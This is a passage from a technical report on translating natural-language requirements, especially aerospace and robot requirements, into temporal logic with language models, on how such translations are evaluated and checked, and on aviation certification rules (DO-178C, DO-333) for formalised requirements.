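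An engineer who knows the system will recognise an odd trace faster than a volunteer and can tell which numbers are plausible. But she also knows what the machine is supposed to do, so she may not notice that the formula fails to require it. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues in which computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned familiar things. Experience did help, and years of using formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

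Evidence from real projects looks more encouraging. Pilots and other outsiders found errors in the formal tables for the collision-avoidance system TCAS II, and the flight guidance engineers readily accepted formulas printed beside their sentences. But nobody could count the errors that reviewers missed in those projects. Researchers can count them in an experiment with known right answers, which is the main advantage of an experiment over a case study.

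The tasks also differ in that engineers more often ask whether a formula matches a sentence, which is closer to the Brown questions, than whether a set of rules guarantees success. If someone can write down what success means, as in the grid game, a program can check the rules against it, so no person needs to. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for goals that are harder to write down, such as watching out for cyclists. Tools alone don't ensure that a formula captures what people want. Greenman and colleagues point out in *Little Tricky Logic* that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, the checker finds no counterexample.

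Both Lincoln Laboratory teams suggest changing what reviewers look at. Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several rules is right, instead of whether one rule is right, so that a habit of saying yes does less harm. Hurley and colleagues propose having a program search for edge cases by using robustness values, which engine testers also use, to find runs that only just satisfy a formula. For the rule about reaching the flag within ten steps, the program might show a robot that arrives at step ten with a red robot two squares away. The reviewer would then be more likely to ask what the rule requires at step eleven.

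## Spacecraft requirements translated by language models

People make more mistakes writing temporal logic than reading it, and language models can now do the writing. In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 79 production requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the Sun when it has lost its orientation. Their tool, AeroReq2LTL, wrote the right formula for 67 of them when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A harder problem is recognising the wrong formulas when there is no expert's answer to compare them with.

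### From a requirements document to a formula

The document that contains a flight software requirement usually also has interface tables. These list the variables that the software reads or writes, with their types, ranges and meanings. AeroReq2LTL uses both parts of the document:

1. A program reads the PDF and separates the requirement paragraphs from the interface tables.
2. Software and aerospace engineers build a data dictionary from the tables. It links the engineers' phrases to variables and values in the code.
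3. A language model rewrites each requirement in a template language, using the dictionary's variables.
4. Fixed rules turn the rewritten sentence into an LTL formula, with no language model involved.

Requirement 39 concerns the loss of signals from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. If the signals are unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the navigation computer must immediately start switching to the star tracker, which finds the satellite's orientation from the stars.

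| Phrase in the requirement | Expression in the software |
|---|---|
| In inertial navigation mode | subMode = INM |
| The BeiDou signal is unavailable | flagBD = FALSE |
| For more than 12.8 seconds | deTCount > 12.8 |
| Transition to the star tracker | flagSTS = TRUE |

With shortened names, the templated sentence is "In inertial mode the computer shall immediately satisfy if no_signal & timer > 12.8 then star_tracker". The fixed rules turn it into

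G((inertial ∧ no_signal ∧ timer > 12.8) → star_tracker)

The earlier tool nl2spec, which is given only the requirement's text, produces a formula of the form G((a ∧ b) → F c). The formula omits the 12.8 seconds and sets no limit on how long the computer may take to switch.

The template language closely resembles FRETish, NASA's restricted English, but its timing field is compulsory, so no sentence defaults to "eventually". In FRETish, however, a sentence with a mode and "immediately" applies only at the first moment of the mode, whereas AeroReq2LTL's rules apply it at every moment. An engineer who pasted the sentence above into FRET would get a requirement that doesn't cover a signal lost later. The template's condition field can hold either a trigger condition or a holding condition, so somebody still has to determine which the author meant.

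The formula also depends on the software's own timer. If a bug kept the timer at zero, the condition would never be true, and the formula would hold vacuously even if the computer did not respond to an hour without a signal. Linking "for more than 12.8 seconds" to a variable in the code makes the formula checkable but assumes that the code measures time correctly. A separate requirement on the timer would cover this.

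### A reversed inequality

Requirement 13 concerns a satellite in "rate damp" mode, in which it slows its rotation. The software switches to another mode once the satellite has turned at less than 0.15 degrees per second on every axis continuously for 44.8 seconds. Ma and colleagues use this requirement to explain what goes wrong when a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, translates the text directly:

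- The model does not connect the requirement to the interface tables, so its propositions don't correspond to variables in the software. Nothing in the sentence reveals that a variable called dwCount records how long the rotation has been slow.
- It splits the long phrase about rotation into several propositions that mean little separately, although engineers treat the phrase as a single condition.
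- It misses the timing implied by "switches from … to". The old mode belongs in the condition, and the new mode should begin in the next program cycle, which requires the operator X.

With these repaired, the formula has the form

G((mode = rate_damp ∧ dwCount > 44.8) → X(mode = new_mode))

For the same English phrase, the paper gives the condition dwCount > 44.8 seconds in its text but dwCount <= 44.8 seconds in its figure of sample dictionary entries.

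| Seconds of slow rotation so far | 0 | 20 | 44.8 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: software must switch in the next cycle | no | no | no | yes |
| Figure: software must switch in the next cycle | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under the figure's version, the software would have to leave rate damp mode while the satellite was still tumbling, and could stay in that mode indefinitely once the satellite was steady. The mistake may exist only in the figure, but it appeared in a paper with eight authors. It is easy to overlook because the variable, the number and the unit are all correct. If the mistake were in the dictionary, every requirement that used the phrase would contain it.

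A model checker would probably expose this error, because correct software would violate the formula at once. A smaller discrepancy would be harder to notice. The software runs every 128 milliseconds, so 44.8 seconds is exactly 350 cycles. A satellite that has rotated slowly for 350 cycles meets the English condition, but "greater than" makes the software wait one more cycle.

### What the 85% counts

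Before the test, a panel of aerospace and formal methods experts wrote formulas by hand for 76 of the 79 requirements. They judged that the other three were architectural summaries with nothing to check. The table shows how many of the 76 each method got right.

| Method | Language model | Right, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | GPT-4o | 27 |
| NL2LTL, an IBM package | GPT-4o | 37 |
| nl2spec | GPT-4o | 46 |
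| AeroReq2LTL | GPT-3.5 | 59 |
| AeroReq2LTL | DeepSeek-V3 | 64 |
| AeroReq2LTL | GPT-4o | 67 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the dictionary | GPT-4o | 53 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the templates | GPT-4o | 41 |

AeroReq2LTL with GPT-4o produced a formula for all 79 requirements, including the three that should not have had one. Of these formulas, 67 were correct, so precision was 85% (67 of 79) and recall was 88% (67 of the 76 requirements that should have had a formula).

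The other methods worked from the text of each requirement alone, so part of AeroReq2LTL's lead comes from having the interface tables. Without the dictionary, the tool confused variables with similar names, such as flagSP and flagSPS. Removing the templates hurt the results more, mainly by causing errors in timing and in what belonged on each side of the implication. Mavridou and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of their projects, where translating requirements into FRETish first gave much more accurate formulas than translating them directly into LTL.

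To build the dictionary, the team extracted 427 requirements and 635 technical terms from eight earlier packages of the same control software, and engineers reviewed the links by hand. The score doesn't measure this work. A company's first project would have no earlier packages to draw on.

The team then passed the 67 correct formulas to a verification tool, which confirmed that the software satisfied 63 of them. They could leave out the nine wrong formulas only because the experts had identified them. Engineers on an ordinary project would check all 79, and a wrong formula that was too weak would pass with the rest. Ma and colleagues estimate that a complete system often has over 1,000 requirements, and at the same error rate about 120 of its formulas would be wrong.

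### When the expert's formula is the weaker one

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool, Req2LTL, in which a language model breaks each requirement into a tree of conditions and time expressions, and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. On 112 requirements for sun-seeking and propulsion software, the tool matched the experts' formula 88.4% of the time with GPT-4o and 86.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o without the tool matched it 43.8% of the time. It identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions but had difficulty putting them together.

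Two examples illustrate GPT-4o's errors. In the first, the requirement is that in "inertial navigation valid mode" the output "will be set to" one of four kinds of navigation computation. With "allowed" for any of the four, the two formulas are:

GPT-4o: G(valid_mode → allowed)

Experts: G(valid_mode → F allowed)

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer as wrong because the system may need some time to choose a computation.

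| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid mode | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Output is one of the four | no | no | no | yes |
| GPT-4o's condition holds | yes | no | no | yes |
| Experts' condition holds | yes | yes | yes | yes |

GPT-4o's formula rejects even a one-cycle delay, which may be too strict. The experts' formula accepts any finite delay, so the navigation output could be wrong for an hour, or throughout a manoeuvre, as long as it was eventually right. A flight engineer would probably not accept that and would more likely allow a set number of cycles, which LTL can express by repeating the X operator.

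Although wrong, the strict formula is also more useful, because a model checker would return a counterexample with a short delay, and someone would then have to ask how much delay was acceptable.

The other example concerns a navigation system that averages the angles from two modules "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. With "exit" for either of those events, the formulas are:

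GPT-4o: G((dual ∧ ¬exit) → average)

Experts: G(dual → (average U exit))

According to Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o misread "unless" as a simple negation when it means "until". But plain "until" requires an exit from two-module operation to happen eventually, so a spacecraft that used both modules correctly for its whole mission without ever regaining GPS would violate the experts' formula. If the formula used "weak until" instead, it would accept the same traces as GPT-4o's answer, provided that two-module operation can end only through one of the listed exits.

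In both examples, a reviewer could reasonably prefer the answer that the study marked as wrong. The 88.4% measures agreement with a small group of experts. Some of the formulas counted as errors may be acceptable, and some of those counted as correct may repeat a weakness in the reference. Nobody outside the project can count them, because the requirements are confidential.

The choice of requirements also affects the score. The team left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL cannot express them. An unlimited delay would be most obviously wrong in these requirements.

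The two spacecraft papers translate even a textbook example differently. The 2025 paper translates "If a holds then c is true until b" as G(a → (c U b)). The 2026 paper leaves out the G, the mistake that Brown University's students made most often.

Req2LTL got 13 of the 112 requirements wrong with GPT-4o, and experts corrected all 13 within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. One requirement was to begin a change of heading "as soon as possible". Req2LTL translated this as "eventually", and the experts changed it to "at the next moment", a deadline the English doesn't state either. The ten minutes cover only repairing formulas already known to be wrong, and finding them among the 112 would take longer.

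### How researchers mark a translation

The easiest measure to compute is BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation that measures how many short sequences of symbols two formulas share. Req2LTL's evaluation replaced the atomic propositions with placeholders before calculating BLEU, so dwCount > 44.8 and dwCount <= 44.8 would look identical. Unaided GPT-4o scored 0.76 out of 1 on the spacecraft requirements, although fewer than half of its formulas were right.

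*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two stricter measures for signal temporal logic. One compares only the structure of the formulas, ignoring variables, thresholds and time limits. The other requires those to match as well, with a small tolerance for rounding. The paper adds human checks because two formulas with different structures can mean the same thing.

Numbers in requirements must be converted because engineers and software use different units. In one example, half an hour, 10,000 feet and 200 knots become 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second. Of the 28,880 examples in the benchmark, 73% need a calculation like this. The translator, a small model that runs locally, uses ordinary programs for the arithmetic.

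A program can also test whether a model's formula is logically equivalent to the reference formula, meaning that both accept exactly the same traces. This avoids penalising a correct formula for being written differently, but if the reference is wrong, the test will reject correct formulas.

| Way of marking | A reversed inequality | A missing "always" |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap with placeholders | Invisible | Small loss of score |
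| Skeleton only | Invisible | Wrong |
| Logical equivalence with placeholders | Invisible | Wrong |
| Logical equivalence with real variables | Wrong | Wrong |
| Expert reading | Wrong if the expert notices | Wrong if the expert notices |

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the translation task the placeholders leave out. It split the task into three steps: "lifting", which finds the phrases that should become propositions; translating the sentence around them; and "grounding", which connects each phrase to a condition in a particular world. In the paper's simulated warehouse, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock).

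The translation tool NL2TL, built on the small language model T5, was 100% correct in all three of the benchmark's worlds when the sentences already contained placeholders. With the other steps included, accuracy fell to 60% for traffic lights, 54% for search and rescue and 46% for the warehouse. Grounding caused most of the drop. In the warehouse, which has 80 kinds of object, even the best model at grounding, GPT-4.1-mini, correctly grounded all the propositions in a sentence only 13% of the time.

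The 46% and the 13% are hard to reconcile, since a formula with a wrong variable should be wrong. The 46% is also the share of warehouse formulas that accepted one good sample trace and rejected one bad one. Two traces are a weak test, and a formula about the wrong object may pass both. The 13% may also be too low, if harmless differences in naming were counted as errors.

The benchmark's own formulas contain at least one fault. One sentence requires a robot to keep taking a photo until a change to a red light "holds infinitely often". The reference formula is

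photo U G F red

If the light turns red infinitely often, the "until" condition is already true at the first moment, so the robot never has to take the photo. A translator that reproduces this formula gets full marks.

Experts can accept several translations of an ambiguous requirement. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Alexandra Newcomb and Omar Ochoa gave 15 requirements from seven public specification documents to six models, five times each. They judged all 450 formulas by hand.

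| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The right-hand column is useful only if somebody can pick out the right formula from the five. The most common fault across all the models was leaving out part of the requirement, which occurred 32 times. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

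The hardest requirement looks simple. When a system selects its control mode automatically, it must allow manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((automatic ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_allowed)

During EMCON, the "if" part is false, so a system that allows override still satisfies the formula. The formula states only when override must be possible, and prohibiting it requires a separate clause, G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_allowed). Only 17% of attempts at this requirement were right, and four of the six models failed all five times. The models also did badly on a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk, while others may only listen. They tended to cover the talker or the listeners, but not both.

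### Newer models and older problems

Researchers at ETH Zürich tested successors of these models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on robot instructions in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, published in November 2026. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference, with the real variables kept.

| Instructions | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | ETH Zürich's small translator |
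|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting places and handling objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested conditions about coloured places | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The two large models each ran once in the cloud, with GPT-6 Astra on a low setting. The small translator runs on the robot. It answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as which place the robot must avoid, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. The result is therefore always a syntactically valid formula, but it doesn't always match the instruction.

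The rover's commands were the easiest to translate, probably because they use 36 known propositions and a fixed set of patterns. A data dictionary and templates restrict spacecraft requirements in a similar way. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 got about 17 of the 599 commands wrong, and some commands in this set involve explosives. On the nested instructions, which combine conditions in unfamiliar ways, both large models were wrong about a quarter of the time.

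The GPT-4o figures for spacecraft requirements are therefore out of date as a measure of what an unaided model can do. It is uncertain how much newer models would improve on them, because robot instructions are usually shorter and more explicit than spacecraft requirements. The requirements in the Req2LTL study averaged 44 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15 in the academic benchmarks.

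*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) used nine of the ten Lockheed Martin flight-control problems. The team left out the tenth, the Beaver autopilot with its disputed bank limit, because they could not convert it into C code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a semi-formal version of each requirement that a person could review. It then turned this version into assertions, which are checks placed inside the C code, and the model checker ESBMC tested them. The team also tried ChatGPT and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama failed at every task.

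Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined with ESBMC reached 46.5% "verification accuracy", about the same as NASA's tools, with fewer false alarms. This figure covers the whole process, so it is a poor measure of how often Claude misunderstood a requirement. The correct verdict was undetermined for 29 requirements, mostly because the calculations were too complex. Claude could also add variables to the code to express things that FRETish could not at the time, such as a count of past events.

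Claude received both the requirement and the C code. This helps with grounding, since the model can look up the variable names, but the model may also describe what the code does instead of what the requirement demands. Something similar happened when human experts rewrote the Beaver's bank-limit requirement to match a counterexample and lost the limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to monitor the results, because the models occasionally misinterpreted a specification.

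### Translating back into English

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that follows the structure of an STL formula to produce an equally precise English version for people without training in logic. This may help engineers who can't judge the formula itself, but in the grid-game experiments, people judged rules no more accurately in literal English than in symbols.

Researchers have also automated the comparison. *TR2MTL*, a framework from 2024, had already used language models to write traffic rules in metric temporal logic. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, asked how to tell whether such a translation is right when no reference exists. They used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's wildlife code, and first-order logic instead of temporal logic. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2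 carried out these steps:

1. Translate the rule into a formula.
2. Translate the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. Translate the new English into a second formula.

A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a language model looks for the step that went wrong, and the system repeats the work from that step. GPT-5.2 was unreliable at finding the faulty step, but the method worked well when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it for that task only.

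To check whether passing the equivalence test indicated a faithful translation, the team used another program to compare the original rule with the English from step 2. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed. Passing is therefore some evidence of a faithful translation, although the comparison program can also make mistakes.

Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement between the two formulas necessary but not sufficient, because both can have the same wrong meaning. For example, step 1 might mistranslate "for 44.8 seconds" as dwCount <= 44.8. Step 2 would correctly describe this formula as "for at most 44.8 seconds", and step 3 would correctly turn that description back into dwCount <= 44.8. The formulas would match, and only a comparison with the original sentence would reveal the error.

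That comparison can still miss an error. The stopping formula G(obstacle → F[0,2] stopped) translates back as "whenever there is an obstacle, the vehicle stops within two seconds". This is almost identical to the original sentence, so comparing the two does not reveal that the formula permits a vehicle to stop briefly and then drive on.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a successful round trip does not always mean the first translation was correct. It proposes comparing the two versions clause by clause, in both directions. This could catch a missing clause, such as the one about people who may only listen to a call, but not an ambiguity present in both versions.

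### Choosing between traces

Another safeguard is to generate several formulas and look for a trace that satisfies one but not another. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a procedure that tries short traces first. If none of these distinguishes two formulas, it builds a machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy one formula but not the other. If the machine accepts no traces, the formulas are equivalent. When the procedure finds a distinguishing trace, the engineer judges whether it meets the requirement, and either answer eliminates one of the formulas.

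For the navigation requirement, the procedure could show the engineer this trace, in which the spacecraft stays in valid mode and the output arrives late:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Output is one of the four | no | no | yes |

If she accepts it, GPT-4o's formula is wrong, and if she rejects it, the experts' formula is wrong. She may also reply that two cycles are acceptable but ten are not, which rules out both formulas and supplies the deadline missing from the English. The procedure requires only a yes or no, so an engineer who answers "yes" without adding the deadline will approve an unlimited delay.

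*NeuroSTAR* (2026) applies the same idea to whole groups of candidate formulas. For each formula, it generates traces that only that formula accepts, and traces that the formula rejects but another candidate accepts. It then uses these traces as feedback to improve the candidates.

Neither method can expose a mistake that all the candidates share. Four models failed the manual override requirement in every attempt. If every candidate formula omitted the prohibition, they would all give the same result for an override during EMCON, and the engineer would never see the trace that reveals the mistake. Drawing candidates from several models would help only if at least one of them translated the requirement correctly. One of the six models did so in four of its five attempts, but the other five produced only one correct formula between them.

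Agreement between one model's repeated attempts is no better a guide to correctness. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often each model wrote a formula with the same structure in two attempts at the same requirement. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, at 37%, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. An equivalence check would treat those variations as the same answer, but it would also match equivalent formulas that were both wrong.

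Any error in grounding also carries over to the traces. If every candidate uses flagSPS where the requirement means flagSP, the engineer sees a table of values for flagSPS and has to notice the extra letter. Showing the dictionary's description beside each variable would help, if the description is correct.

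## Aviation certification and the correctness of a formalised requirement

An aircraft manufacturer that wants to use a formula as safety evidence has to convince a regulator, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The main reference for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. They also published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods that includes a rule about translation errors.

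### Requirements as the reference for all later evidence

DO-178C sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, the most critical software had to meet 66 objectives, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011), a talk by a member of the group that drafted the supplement.

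The objectives follow a chain of documents, which Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. Software engineers derive high-level software requirements from the system requirements. They use these to write a software architecture and low-level requirements, then write source code, and finally produce the executable code that runs on the aircraft. At each step, somebody has to show that the output complies with the input.

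They also have to show that the two match item by item, which the standard calls traceability. The lower level must implement every requirement and include only what the requirements call for. This check would have flagged the Mars Polar Lander's rule against using touchdown data above 12 metres, because nothing in the software document corresponded to it.

Engineers also write test cases for each requirement, then use structural coverage analysis to measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If the tests never reach some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the aircraft doesn't use that code.

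All this evidence shows only whether the software meets the system requirements. As Joyce points out, DO-178B covers verification but not validation. Software that opened an A320's spoilers at the specified load of 6,300 kilograms per leg could meet every objective even if that load were wrong, because system engineers choose it.

### What a proof can replace

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, so each applicant had to persuade the regulator from scratch. Airbus did so for the A380, apparently with some difficulty. One complaint that led to DO-333, the formal methods supplement, was that regulators had no objective criteria for judging a formal methods project.

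The draft of DO-333 that Brown and colleagues describe defines a formal method as a mathematical analysis of a model whose notation has one exact meaning. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. Developers must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of values that a sensor can send. If this rule had applied to the Mars Polar Lander, a modeller who assumed that its touchdown sensors could only be working or permanently stuck would have had to justify that assumption, which the leg test of June 1997 contradicted.

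A sound analysis can replace reviews of requirements, design and source code for many objectives. It suits requirements containing "always" or "never" better than testing does, because no finite set of tests can cover every case. It can also replace some tests of the executable code, such as those that measure a program's longest running time or its memory use. Engineers who prove a property of the source code must also show that the executable code has the same property.

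Some testing remains mandatory however much a developer proves. According to Joyce, the drafting group thought that engineers could establish coverage of a software component by proof or by tests, but not yet by a mixture. If any tests help show that the executable code complies with its requirements, the usual structural coverage analysis applies. A developer might then need almost as much testing as before, in addition to the proofs.

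### What counts as a correct formalisation

The supplement calls its rule on translation "requirement formalization correctness". In the draft that Joyce quotes, the rule applies to any requirement put into a formal notation for analysis. Review or analysis should demonstrate that the formula is "a conservative representation of the informal requirement". According to a note, this may be difficult if the gap between the formula and the informal requirement is too large.

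The draft defines a conservative representation as a simplified version of something, chosen so that whatever is true of the simplified version is also true of the original. Joyce's example is a power supply with three inputs, x, y and z. Leaving out y can produce a model which implies that after z, the power stays off until x arrives. This is false of the real system, so the model isn't conservative. A conservative model would allow the power to come on without x. It would support fewer conclusions, but they would all be true of the real system.

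The definition is harder to apply to a requirement, because a requirement can be either the goal or a premise of a proof. It is the goal when engineers prove that the software meets it, and a premise when they prove that the software requirements together guarantee a system requirement.

Suppose the English requirement allows a vehicle two seconds to stop and the formula allows only one. As a goal, the stricter formula is safe, because any vehicle that meets it also meets the English requirement. Now suppose the vehicle never exceeds 10 metres per second and a system requirement allows it 15 metres to stop. With the formula as a premise, the system requirement can be proved, since the vehicle covers at most 10 metres in one second. But a programmer working from the English could build a vehicle that takes two seconds to stop and covers nearly 20 metres.

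| Formula compared with the English | Proof that the software meets it | Proof that it guarantees a system requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Also valid for the English | May fail for the English |
| Weaker | May fail for the English | Also valid for the English |
| Same meaning | Valid | Valid |

Software requirements in the middle of the chain serve as both goals and premises, so their formulas need to match the English exactly. The usual concern is a goal formula that is too weak, such as the stopping formula that let a vehicle creep towards an obstacle. The rule excludes such a formula only if the reviewer notices the weakness.

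The rule does not specify a reviewer. For many objectives on the most critical software, DO-178C requires independence, meaning that a tool or someone other than the developer verifies the item. The verifier does not need different knowledge from the developer, so a second logician can provide independence without knowing whether a momentary stop is acceptable. The dressing robot team went further by having both a domain expert and a FRET expert review its requirements.

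In 2011 Joyce thought it unclear what regulators would accept as proof that a formula or model is conservative. He attributed this to the committee's wish to accommodate every kind of formal method. He also observed that engineers often deliberately build models that are not conservative, because a counterexample from such a model can still lead them to a real fault. Finding no counterexample in one of these models doesn't count as evidence for certification.

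### A flight guidance system as a certification case

In 2012 NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how the supplement could work in practice. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents the result. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller, who had also led the study of 281 flight guidance requirements, did most of the work. They used another two-sided flight guidance system and produced evidence by theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which calculates facts about every possible run of a program, such as the most memory it can use, without running it.

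The case studies concern the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. NASA presents them as illustrations rather than a complete certification effort, so they don't show that a regulator would accept the evidence. The table applies the draft guidance described by Brown and colleagues to a system of this kind.

| Objective | What a proof can show | What people or tests must still do |
|---|---|---|
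| Requirements are consistent | No formulas conflict | Resolve any conflict before further analysis |
| Design complies with requirements | The mode logic satisfies each formula | Review each formula against its English sentence |
| Requirements added by the software team are justified | Nothing | Review why each one exists |
| Set of requirements is complete | Every input condition has a specified output, and every output has specified input conditions | Add what is missing, or measure structural coverage |
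| Executable code complies | The source code complies and translation preserved its properties | Run the mandatory tests |

The earlier study's ranking of simultaneous button presses probably belongs in the third row. A model checker can confirm that the software follows the ranking, but only someone who knows the cockpit can judge whether abandoning a landing should take priority over the flight director switch.

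The completeness objective addresses a gap that a list of "shall" sentences can easily leave. Lockheed Martin's requirements for an autopilot near obstacles would fail the objective because they did not state what happens when no condition for changing state holds. The Mars Polar Lander's software document would probably pass because it specified a response to two successive touchdown readings at any altitude, although that response was wrong.

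A developer who relies on an analysis tool's output instead of checking it by hand may have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. Developers have rarely done this for formal methods tools. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa carried out a simulated qualification for NASA of Kind 2, the model checker from the Lockheed Martin study. Qualification would reduce the risk that Kind 2 wrongly reports a property as proved. It would not have caught the rewritten bank-limit requirement, because the model did satisfy that formula.

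### Cars and learned functions

Two international standards cover similar ground for cars. One, ISO 26262, concerns harm caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and expects engineers to combine natural language with another notation. It favours informal notations, such as free-form diagrams, for A and B, and semi-formal ones, such as state diagrams with a fixed syntax, for C and D. It recommends formal notations at every grade but never gives them its strongest recommendation, so a steering controller can meet grade D without formal notation.

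ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor does not work in fog or the specification left out a situation. The Warsaw accident would be an aviation equivalent, since the spoilers worked as specified. The standard does not prescribe a notation. Developers look for scenarios in which the intended function is hazardous, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and try to reduce the remaining risk. This treats an incomplete specification as a hazard in itself, whereas DO-333's completeness check only tests whether the existing requirements cover every combination of the inputs already listed.

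DO-178C relies on a chain of documents that lets an engineer trace a line of code to a low-level requirement. Machine learning breaks this chain because nobody can trace one of a neural network's millions of parameters in the same way. The concept papers of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore base much of the assurance on the data. Developers would define the conditions in which the function has to work, known as its operational design domain, and show that the training and test data represent them. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with less critical uses, and separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards.

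Under this approach, part of the requirement is a description of a data set. A pilot may find it easier to judge whether the images include enough landings in heavy rain than to judge a formula. But the images cannot show how the network must behave in rain heavier than any they contain.

### How developers write requirements

The best available figures on practice come from a survey by Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025). The survey ran from April to June 2019, so its results predate the language models now used to write formulas. Of the 129 people who started it, 110 qualified because they had worked on autonomous systems or with software models. Only 38 of them described autonomous components, and the question about requirements covered 51 components.

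For those components, developers used natural language more than twice as often as any kind of formal specification. The true ratio may be higher, because the researchers invited over 300 people who had published papers on autonomy, and they probably know more about formal methods than most developers. For 31 components, developers specified the requirements in the same way as for the rest of the system, but this answer doesn't show which method they used.

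The survey is weaker evidence about certified aircraft. Of its respondents, 40% came from the space industry and 16% from aviation. Nearly half worked on applications where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, but only 24% of the 41 who answered the question on certification reported that their system had gone through certification. Those respondents named NASA standards, a security guide or internal standards, and none named DO-178C.

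Proof was also rarely used to check autonomous components. Simulation, conventional tests and manual reviews each made up about a fifth of the methods that respondents named, and automated analysis of models made up 3%. Monitoring was more common. When asked how they supervised components in operation, 29% named range checks on variables and 21% named checks on requirements. Engineers can do both without temporal logic, so these figures don't measure its use.

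Survey respondents reported that system complexity caused moderate or major difficulty in developing 67% of the components, and uncertainty about the surroundings did so for 57%. Both also make a formula harder to write and a model harder to check, although the survey did not cover why people avoid formal methods.

### What holds formal methods back

Certification was expected to become a reason to use formal methods, and Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) lists it alongside lower costs and greater confidence. In *FM@Collins*, a conference talk about work at the company's successor, Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2019) answered "Maybe" to whether formal methods could satisfy certification objectives and "Some, but not all" to whether they could eliminate testing. If most tests must remain, a company saves less by adding proofs.

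Brown and colleagues accept that formalising requirements can take more effort than writing them in ordinary language. They argue that finding errors early generally saves more effort than formalising adds, but they give no figures. Their claim is plausible, given how many errors the flight guidance team found before any flight software existed. It is less certain for a company formalising requirements for the first time, which also has to train its staff, choose tools and perhaps qualify those tools.

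*Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, about trials at Rockwell Collins, suggests that people still associate the term "formal methods" with early prototypes. It adds that some successful methods now go by other names, such as model-based development, and that companies have less reason than researchers to publicise their work. Surveys may therefore undercount the use of formal methods, because an engineer who runs a checker inside a modelling tool may not think of it as a formal method.

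Farrell and colleagues report that some of the problems raised at their 2024 workshop have solutions that academics know well but practitioners do not regularly use. They also list adequate evidence for certifying autonomous systems among the unsolved challenges, partly because engineers have to model unpredictable surroundings and components whose inner workings they cannot inspect.
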